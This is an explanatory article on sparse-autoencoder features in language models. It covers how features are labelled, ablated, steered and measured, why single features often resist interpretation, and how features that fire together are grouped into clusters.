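# Clusters of co-activating features and the causal explanation of language model behaviour

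## What is a feature, and how is its effect on a model measured?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal computation. Many researchers now describe a large language model's computation in terms of *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to pick out. One SAE can yield hundreds to millions of features. Some have an obvious meaning, such as text in Arabic script, but many have no meaning that a reader can see, or no measurable effect on the output when a researcher removes them one at a time. Several research groups have therefore gathered features that fire together into clusters, given each cluster a theme, and tested it as a whole.

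### Layers, the residual stream and superposition

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The *residual stream* is the running total of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector at one layer and one token is an *activation*, written *a* below. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one number, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities.

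Interpreting each neuron, or each number in an activation, separately works badly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Since most concepts are absent from most texts, the slight overlaps between these directions rarely cause trouble.

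### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, the task is to recover the directions. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list:

f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = Σ f_i·d_i + b_dec

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets (biases), and d_i is the decoder's learned direction for feature i. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, does this by replacing negative numbers with zero. The length of f is the *dictionary width*. Training penalises both the difference between â and a and the use of many features at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. On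 average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

As a toy example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features. Let d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), with no offset, and let the encoder return f = (2, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). If the true activation was (5.2, 3.9), the *reconstruction error*, ε = a − â, is (0.2, −0.1). In practice this error is not negligible. The Claude SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1–15% of the variance for its SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model.

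A small error also does not prove that the SAE has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of four SAE designs on data whose true features were known. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of these found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth found nearly all the features, but only 43% in a more realistic version of the test. An SAE feature is therefore best treated as a candidate unit until other evidence supports it.

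### How a feature gets its label

The first kind of evidence comes from reading the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. A person or a language model writes a short description of what they share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through the model being studied, then had Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, describe each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. Using only the strongest excerpts tends to produce a clear description that fits only those cases, while using excerpts spread evenly over all strengths of activation can produce one too vague to be useful.

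Two methods are standard for scoring the label. In *simulation*, a second language model receives the label and a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, uses a scale from 0 to 10 for these predictions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. If a feature fires at 0, 0, 8, 0 on the four words "please don't stop now", a prediction of 0, 0, 9, 0 correlates perfectly.

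In *detection*, the second model only has to identify which whole passages activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it does not, plus a harder set of inactive passages on which a similar feature fires. Detection tests whether a label rules out contexts where the feature is inactive. This matters because features are inactive nearly all the time. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts.

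A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case but wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on "bus stop". The label "stop after don't" makes no false predictions but misses the cases after "won't". Simulation tends not to penalise the first mistake. It agrees only partly with detection. In EleutherAI's tests, simulation scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of scores from detection and fuzzing, a token-level variant of detection.

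This approach fails entirely for some features because their meaning lies in their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. To find such features, or to check what any feature does, researchers have to change the feature's activation and observe the result.

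### Taking features out

The basic intervention is *ablation*. To ablate a set S of features, a researcher subtracts their contributions from the activation and lets the remaining layers run on what is left:

a′ = a − Σ f_i·d_i, with the sum over the features in S

The operation is the same whether the set holds one feature or several hundred. In the toy case, ablating the third feature subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (2.2, −0.1). A common variant, mean ablation, sets each feature to its average over a dataset instead of zero. This removes what is particular to the prompt but keeps the feature's usual level. Studies also differ in where they ablate. Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature over a whole passage, while Templeton and colleagues did so at one token position at a time, and effect sizes from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

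The formula leaves the reconstruction error in place because it starts from a, not â. Marks et al. and Templeton et al. both work this way. The alternative is to drop the error by feeding the edited reconstruction to the next layer. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval et al., 2025) does this in its introduction to steering. In the toy case, dropping the error gives (2, 0) instead of (2.2, −0.1).

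The difference is large in a real model, though it looks trivial there, because dropping the error changes the output even when nothing has been ablated. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors from the residual stream "severely disrupts the model". Anyone who ablates a cluster in a reconstruction-only run and compares the result with the untouched model will count that disruption as part of the cluster's effect. The correct baseline is a reconstruction-only run with every feature intact, but even then the result describes an impaired model. If the error is kept, it still contains whatever the SAE failed to capture about a concept. That information survives the ablation, so a small effect may mean that the SAE missed part of the concept.

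### Putting a number on the effect

Suppose a model is completing "John feels" after John has said he wants to be alone, a prompt used by Templeton and colleagues. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to "sad", 0.2 to "happy" and 0.1 to everything else. After an ablation, these probabilities change to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. All the probabilities here are invented.

The *logit difference* is the logit of one token minus the logit of another, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here it falls from ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 to ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, a drop of 1.03. For comparison, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a task in which the correct name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 3.5 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1.

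The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two distributions across all tokens. To calculate it, multiply each token's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then add up the results: 0.5·ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.2) + 0 = 0.11. The last term is zero if the ablation doesn't change the probability of any other token. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

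These measures can disagree sharply. For example, an ablation might halve the probabilities of both "sad" and "happy", to 0.35 and 0.1, and spread the lost probability evenly over other words. The logit difference stays at 1.25, because the ratio between the two probabilities is unchanged, but the KL divergence rises to 0.63. A large KL divergence can therefore come from general damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. For this reason, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference, which cancels out anything that pushes both answers up or down together. KL divergence remains useful when there is no single pair of answers to compare, or as a check on side effects.

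Probability is a poorer measure of an effect when it is near 0% or 100%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 extra logits, yet the probability rises by less than one percentage point. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same experiment on GPT-2 XL made the last token of a sentence's subject appear more important when the effect was measured in probability than in logit difference.

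### Swapping values in and turning them up

*Activation patching* replaces a feature's value with the one it has on another prompt, rather than removing the feature as ablation does, and measures how the model's output changes. Marks and colleagues use the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure log P("are") − log P("is"). Suppose this difference is −3 on the singular prompt. If copying in one feature's value from the plural prompt raises it to −1, the patch has an effect of +2, and the odds of "are" against "is" have grown about sevenfold. Because the two prompts differ only in grammatical number, this effect is easier to attribute to a specific cause than the effect of an ablation.

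*Steering* sets a feature to a value the researcher picks, often far above the values it normally takes. Raising the third toy feature from 5 to 15 adds 10·(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to the activation. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its observed maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. They also note that interesting results typically required values outside the feature's normal range, and that values around a hundred times the maximum made the output nonsense. Steering therefore shows what a feature can do when pushed to such values, but is weaker evidence of what it does ordinarily.

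### Firing on a topic and affecting the output

A feature's label is based on a correlation, since the feature tends to fire when a topic is present. Templeton and colleagues observe that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and still have no function. An intervention tests whether the feature changes the model's output.

In the best cases, correlational and causal evidence agree. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. The correlational evidence is that Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The causal evidence is that ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

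The most active features are often not the ones with the largest effects on the output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how ablating each active feature changed the logit difference between "Sacramento" and "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activation. Across this prompt and the one about John, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was 0.12. The correlation with ablation effect was 0.81 for *attribution*, a gradient-based estimate that multiplies a feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to the feature's direction. Two prompts are a small sample, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked.

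Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs alone can determine the size, or even the sign, of some interventions' effects. An intervention can push the activation in a direction that the observed natural prompts never produced, and two models that behave identically on all those prompts could respond differently to that push. Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, gradients correctly predicted the sign of a single-feature ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had an effect, while a linear fit to the observed data did so in 17–35%. In their example, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a correlational method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating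 the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

All of this applies to clusters too. Even if a group of features fires together on medical text, only an intervention can show that the model uses them to produce medical answers.

A single feature may be too small a unit for explaining a model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature did. Larger dictionaries can split one feature into several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they had to steer so strongly because they changed one feature without changing the features with related meanings that usually activate with it. But removing a group of features also removes more of the activation, which will usually change the output more, whatever the features have in common. Is the right unit one feature or a group?

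## Why do many features resist interpretation one at a time?

A single feature can fail as an explanation in three ways. It may have no coherent label. It may have a label that fits the passages used to write it but doesn't fit new text or the effects of steering the feature. Or the label may be accurate, but ablating the feature barely changes the model's behaviour. Grouping features might solve one of these problems but not another, so showing that it helps requires separate evidence for each.

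### Features with no coherent label

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, report "many" features in Llama 3.1 8B for which they had no meaningful interpretation, but they did not count them. Two other works from the same year do report what share of features were interpretable, though each used its own standard and neither relied on human readers.

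Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpreted features from the model's weights instead of from passages. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". They counted a feature as semantic if it passed three tests: its top ten tokens were spelled alike, those tokens had similar embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model), and the feature influenced only a few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three. The feature index numbers shown for the 9B model suggest a dictionary of about 16,000 features per layer.

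The other three quarters are not necessarily uninterpretable. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features must fail each test. A feature that promoted "doctor", "nurse" and "hospital" would have an obvious theme but do badly on the spelling test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged samples of features without being shown their classification, and its judgements agreed closely with the tests (Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it too assessed only whether the tokens belonged together. The share of features classed as interpretable also depends heavily on depth, rising in Llama 3.1 8B from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. When Liu and Deng looked instead at which input tokens activate a feature, the share was high in the early layers and fell to almost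 zero after the first third.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, checked features against an outside standard, five biological databases. The features came from Geneformer and scGPT, two models that were trained on gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells and handle genes roughly as a language model handles words. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest activations and tested whether they overlapped with any database entry more than chance would predict. In Geneformer, with 4,608 features at each of 18 layers, 41–55% of the features in a layer had no match. In scGPT, with 2,048 features at each of 12 layers, 69% had none. These matches are not human judgements of meaning either, and an unmatched feature might reflect biology that no database lists.

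Kendiukhov also grouped Geneformer's features by co-activation. At the four layers examined, 95–98.5% of the unmatched features were in a group that also contained matched ones. But each layer had only 6–12 groups, which together covered at least 96% of all features. As Kendiukhov acknowledges, almost any feature, meaningful or not, would have shared a group with matched ones. When the grouping used shared genes instead, only 2–3% of the unmatched features formed clusters of their own.

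### Labels that fail on new text or under steering

Ronge and colleagues used public SAEs with about 32,000 features at each of Llama's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels were accurate. A layer-18 feature for mentions of coffee fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and raising its activation changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a cocktail to coffee.

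A different feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee" but responds to the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". Steering results were consistent with this. Given a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unmodified model wrote "coffin", while the model with the feature pushed strongly negative wrote "casket" instead. Ronge and colleagues found a similar feature whose label is about Morocco but which also fires on "morsel" and "morals".

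The "coff" feature is meaningful, since what it fires on matches its effect. Only its label is wrong, presumably because "coff" mostly appears in text about coffee. More varied excerpts could correct the label without any grouping. Grouping features by label could even hide the mistake, because this feature would go into a coffee cluster, and suppressing that cluster would suppress mentions of coffins as well as coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that such labels exist but not how common they are.

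A label can also describe the triggering text correctly and still mislead readers about what steering will do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, that fires most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature simply controls disclaimers, lowering it should make them rarer and raising it should not. They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it is sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each question at every steering setting. The settings are distances along the feature's direction, in a layer where the average activation has a length of about 1,577.

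| Steering setting | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model wrote in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought. But part of this change is damage to the text, since only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of marked repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

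A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B is a cleaner example. Lowering it by 200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of these answers stayed free of marked repetition. One would expect the drop in disclaimers from the label, but not the change of voice. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, partly because the text usually became repetitive before steering was strong enough to change the model's style. The two cases therefore show the risk of testing a label at only one steering strength, but they are not evidence that most labels fail this way.

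Labels that describe the text on which a feature fires also leave out what the feature does inside the model, which for some features is mainly to direct attention. Attention moves information between token positions. Each of its parallel units, called heads, matches a *query* from one position against *keys* from others. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights how each feature would affect the queries and keys of the next layer. They found features that direct nearly all of a head's simulated attention to about ten other features, and features that attract strong attention from many. Ablating a feature of the first kind changed the attention pattern in the predicted head far more than ablating a comparison feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of equal length. The median ratio between the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 across the models and layers tested.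 The ratios are so large partly because ablating the comparison features had little effect, and they don't establish how much the change in attention matters for the final output.

### Good labels, small effects

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied an image classifier that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. From an SAE with 8,192 features, Sharma picked eight with recognisable themes, such as cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches on which it fired most strongly and set the feature to zero across the whole image containing each patch. The logit of the correct family fell by only 0.098 on average, and no predictions changed. Sharma measured these drops against a run that used the SAE's reconstruction with no features removed,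 so SAE error does not inflate them.

Blurring the area where the feature fired, along with neighbouring patches, had a much larger effect. The correct logit fell by 4.5 and 22% of predictions changed, compared with 4.5% when a random area was blurred. Sharma infers that the classifier spreads its evidence over several features and positions, and suggests ablating groups of related features next. The inference is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because blurring also destroys information unrelated to the feature's theme. The labels are also approximate. The feature for rear landing gear sometimes fired on engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s.

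Kendiukhov's ablations in Geneformer look like contrary evidence. Kendiukhov set each of 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 to zero in turn and compared the logit change at the genes covered by the feature's annotation with the change at all other genes. The change at the annotated genes was more than twice as large for 30 features and more than ten times as large for six. In scGPT, none of 50 features reached a ratio of two, and the median was 0.98, so a typical feature affected its annotated genes no more than other genes. But the scGPT test is weak because Kendiukhov had not saved the real expression levels and gave every gene the same value instead, which probably hid some of the effect.

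The Geneformer and aircraft results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be specific and still be too small to change a model's output. Kendiukhov tested whether the effect fell on the right genes, while Sharma tested whether it was big enough to change the classifier's answer. The average logit change at the annotated genes was −0.116, about the size of the drop in the aircraft classifier, although logits from different models are not strictly comparable.

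If removing one feature has little effect because others can compensate for it, removing several together should have a larger effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this in Qwen with three features labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Pushing any one of them down by 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Pushing all three down by 500 turned 7 of 72 answers into sentence skeletons filled with meaningless codes. Pushing the philosophy feature alone down by 1,000, which displaces the activation about as far, produced 1 such answer in 90. Pushing five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push, produced none in 360 answers.

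So the effect depends on which features are in the set. However, six of the seven broken answers were recipes or tyre instructions, which are unrelated to the features' labels, and the other sets damaged the text more often in other ways. The experiment supports the idea that features can matter jointly, but gives little reason to think this group explains talk about minds. Grouping also does not always reveal a hidden role. One set of fifteen name features was unnecessary even when removed together, and some features in fine-tuned models are inert.

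An ablation can also do nothing because the feature was never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) matched 22 known concepts in a toy model to the features of a well-trained SAE by direction. Two of the matches were almost perfect, yet the matched feature never fired when its concept was present. In both cases, the model had stored two concepts as opposite directions, and the SAE had one feature for the pair, which fired for only one of the concepts. The same check on GPT-2 small found one such feature among seven matches. Researchers who choose a feature by its direction can avoid this problem by checking that it fires when the concept is present.

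### Feature splitting

Many features resist interpretation one at a time for several reasons, and the simplest is the size of the dictionary. A small SAE has to cover a broad concept with one feature, while a larger one can use a separate feature for each variety of the concept and fit it more closely. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. Each narrower feature covers only some cases of the concept, so a broad label is wrong for it, and ablating it leaves the others in place.

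Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe one feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect when features split one concept like this, they train a linear classifier on the single most useful feature and then on the best two. If the second feature makes the classifier much better, as it does for the letter L, the two features probably represent parts of one concept.

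Related features can be hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in layer 18 of Llama, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They wrote a list of ten fitting terms for each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists.

Grouping is a natural remedy for splitting, because the pieces together cover the original concept. Whether co-activation can identify the pieces depends on how the concept split. Several of the coffee features respond to the same terms, so co-activation would group them. Counting co-activation token by token would not group the two L features, since no token starts with both a capital and a lower-case letter, but the two might still fire in the same passages.

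### Feature absorption

Absorption happens when one concept always implies another. For example, every occurrence of "short" is a word that starts with S. Suppose the model represents these two facts as perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each fact needs both, at strength 1 each. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the strengths, giving 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short".

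Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy SAE with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever both were present.

They then found the "short" example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for words starting with S works well on most tokens but is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. To see which feature the model used, they prompted it for the word's first letter and ablated the active features one by one. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the correct letter's logit. Once they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They report that absorption occurred in all of the several hundred language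 model SAEs they tested, and that changing the dictionary width or sparsity did not get rid of it.

This mechanism can cause two of the failures. The label "starts with S" wrongly predicts that the general feature will fire on "short", and ablating that feature on the word has no effect even though the model is using the concept. A group containing the general feature and the specific ones that fire in its place would cover the concept. But the general feature is inactive precisely when the specific one fires, so a method that looks for features active on the same tokens will tend to put them in different groups. Ablating the whole group would also remove the rest of what the model represents about the word "short", making the intervention less specific.

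### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle. If they are spaced evenly around a unit circle, with Monday at angle 0, each day has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a feature that captured only this direction would have the same value for both days. Moving forward one day is a rotation, which requires both coordinates.

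Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Engels and colleagues that found irreducibly multi-dimensional features in language models. Interventions in that work indicated that the model computes with the whole subspace rather than any single direction in it. A group of features is then the right unit in principle, provided its members span the subspace, but co-activation may again fail to identify the group. For example, an SAE could cover the circle representing days of the week with one feature per day. These features would seldom fire on the same token, although they might often appear in the same passage.

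### Very dense features

A few features are active on nearly all tokens. Ronge and colleagues list several with a density above 90%, including one in layer 15 of Llama whose label is about climate change but which is active on 96.67% of tokens. Excerpts chosen for strong activation cannot reveal this, because they show where a feature is most active, not how often it is active. Ablating such a feature changes the activation on almost every token, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to the subject in its label.

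Grouping does not help with very dense features. A feature with a density of 0.9667 can be active together with another feature at most 1/0.9667 = 1.03 times as often as chance predicts, even if it is active every time the other one is. A measure that corrects for chance will therefore show almost no link between the dense feature and any other. A raw count of shared tokens will show links to every other feature, so unless someone filters the dense feature out first, it could end up in a cluster on any theme. Ablating that cluster would then disturb nearly every token.

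## How are features that fire together found and grouped?

To group features by co-activation, a researcher has to choose a measure of how strongly any two features are linked and a rule that turns these links into groups. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, which is too many to check by hand, and a poor measure or rule can produce orderly-looking clusters that mean little.

### Measuring co-activation

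Suppose a sample has 10,000 tokens. Feature A fires on 100 of them, feature B fires on 80, and both fire on 60. B fires on 0.8% of all tokens, so if the two features were unrelated, B would fire on only 0.8 of A's 100 tokens on average. The actual number, 60, is 75 times as high.

Feature D is very dense, firing on 9,000 tokens, including 95 of the 100 on which A fires. We would expect 90 joint firings by chance alone, so the 95 are almost no evidence that A and D are related. A raw count of joint firings would still rank D above B as a partner of A, because B fires with A only 60 times.

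Dividing the actual count by the chance prediction would fix this case but create another problem. Two features that each fire once, on the same token, would score 10,000, far above A and B, on the evidence of one token. *Jaccard similarity* instead divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. For A and B it is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. For A and D it is 95/(100 + 9,000 − 95), or about 0.01, because D fires on thousands of tokens where A does not. The pair with a single shared token would still score 1, the maximum, so Jaccard similarity is reliable only for features that fire some minimum number of times.

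The main alternative is correlation. If each token counts as 1 when a feature is active and 0 when it is not, the ordinary correlation between two features is the *phi coefficient*:

φ = (n₁₁·n₀₀ − n₁₀·n₀₁) / √(n_A·(N − n_A)·n_B·(N − n_B))

Here N is the number of tokens, and features A and B fire on n_A and n_B of them. Both fire on n₁₁ tokens, neither on n₀₀, only A on n₁₀, and only B on n₀₁. For A and B, the formula gives (60·9,880 − 40·20)/√(100·9,900·80·9,920) = 0.67.

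Two more features show where the measures differ. Feature C fires on only ten tokens, all among the 100 on which A fires, as might happen if C represented a narrow case of A's concept. Feature E is as dense as D but unrelated to it.

| Pair | Joint firings | Chance predicts | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| A and D | 95 | 90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
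| D and E | 8,100 | 8,100 | 0.82 | 0 |

D and E are unrelated, but they must overlap because each is active on 90% of tokens. Jaccard gives them a higher score than A and B, while phi correctly gives zero. So Jaccard prevents links between dense and sparse features, but not among dense features. It also gives A and C a low score, because the Jaccard similarity of two features cannot exceed the ratio of their densities, which is 0.1 here.

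*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compared Jaccard and phi with three other measures that use the same counts. The Dice score ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which the rarer one fires. It is at its maximum of 1 for A and C, but it is also 0.95 for A and D. The simple matching coefficient is the share of tokens on which two features agree, including those on which neither fires. It is 0.994 for A and B, but it would still be 0.982 for A and a feature that fired on 80 tokens on which A did not. With sparse features, it therefore hardly separates related pairs from unrelated ones.

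All five measures ignore how strongly a feature fires. Correlations between activation strengths take this into account, and some researchers use them to link features in different layers. Strength can matter even within a layer, since two features may always fire together while one grows stronger as the other weakens.

### From linked pairs to clusters

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B by counting joint firings on single tokens. Their pipeline runs as follows:

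1. Run text through the model and record which features are active on each token. For GPT-2 Small, activations below 1.5 count as inactive, which removes some noise.
2. Count the tokens on which each pair of features is active together.
3. Convert the counts to Jaccard similarities.
4. Treat the features as points in a graph, with each similarity as a link between two points, and delete all links below a threshold. A binary search finds the threshold at which the largest connected group has at most 200 features.
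5. Collect texts that activate a cluster and analyse how the activations of its features vary together.

Before the fourth step, weak links join most features to many others, so there are few separate groups to study. After it, many features have no links left, and the rest form clusters of two or more. Each cluster is a connected piece of the graph, so two features can belong to the same cluster without ever firing together if a chain of strong links joins them.

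The limit of 200 is a choice. Because the largest group determines the threshold for the whole dictionary, one big, tightly linked group can force a high threshold that cuts weaker but meaningful links elsewhere. This happened in Gemma, where many features fired together on the token that marks the start of a text. Clarke and colleagues had to leave special tokens out of the counts before the method gave usable clusters.

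The last step uses *principal component analysis* (PCA). If a cluster has five features, each token has five activations, which together define a point in five-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction along which these points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two or three of these directions shows whether the cluster as a whole sorts its tokens in a meaningful way.

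### What the clusters look like

One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has eight features, seven of which each respond to a different day of the week. These seven rarely fire on the same token, but the eighth feature, the *hub*, connects them because it fires alongside each of them on some tokens. The model has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space, and the hub fires on day tokens without the space. PCA arranges the days in order around a ring, with the tokens without a space forming a separate ring.

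A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from an SAE with about 16,000 features, fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its hub feature fires in every case, and several other features act as modifiers, including one that responds to "some of" and another that responds to "all of". Both are active on intermediate phrases, but their relative strength varies with the amount, with the "some of" feature stronger for "many of" and the "all of" feature stronger for "almost all of". Recording only whether each feature was on or off would lose this difference.

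The pattern depends partly on the SAE. The "of" cluster comes from an SAE in which about 80 features are active on an average token. In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with an average of 22 active features, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster of five features whose categories were much more distinct. The smooth blending of amounts may therefore reflect how many features the SAE can use at once, as well as how Gemma represents amounts.

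In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, five features fire mostly on one- and two-character tokens in the last part of social media links, the string of letters and digits after the site's name. Four of them are most active at different distances from the start of the string. PCA separates the single-character tokens by position, so the cluster might let the model recover how far into the string it is. Clarke and colleagues have not yet tested how accurately the position can be recovered. The fifth feature responds mainly to lower-case letters, so a cluster with an apparent theme can include a feature that does something else.

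Other clusters seem to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. One group of five features in the same layer fires on "how". Some respond to questions ("How did you guys meet?"), some to degree ("how difficult this issue is") and some to manner. When a phrase has two possible readings, as with "how I train you", activation splits between the features for each. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the split may represent the model's uncertainty, but they have not shown that the model uses it that way.

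These clusters are selected examples. For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable cases among clusters of five to seven features, and they describe the search as qualitative and not exhaustive. They also report that Gemma's clusters were generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. The examples therefore show that grouping features by co-activation can produce meaningful clusters, but not what share of the clusters are meaningful. The evidence also comes entirely from activations, since no cluster was ablated or steered.

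Clarke and colleagues found that most features in these clusters could be interpreted alone, and that their separate meanings predicted what their combinations did. The day-of-the-week hub is an exception. Its strongest examples make it look like a second feature for Tuesday, and its role in marking missing spaces appears only when it is read together with the other seven features. Another exception is a cluster in layer 21 of Gemma with three features that all seem to respond to "first". Comparing them across the whole cluster shows that one does respond more strongly to "first", while the other two respond about equally to all ordinal words.

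### Why wider dictionaries have smaller clusters

Clarke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 analysis on SAEs with widths from 768 to 49,152, all trained on the same layer. The average cluster was smaller in wider SAEs. The share of features that belonged to a cluster also fell with width, but eventually levelled off. The trend was similar in Gemma.

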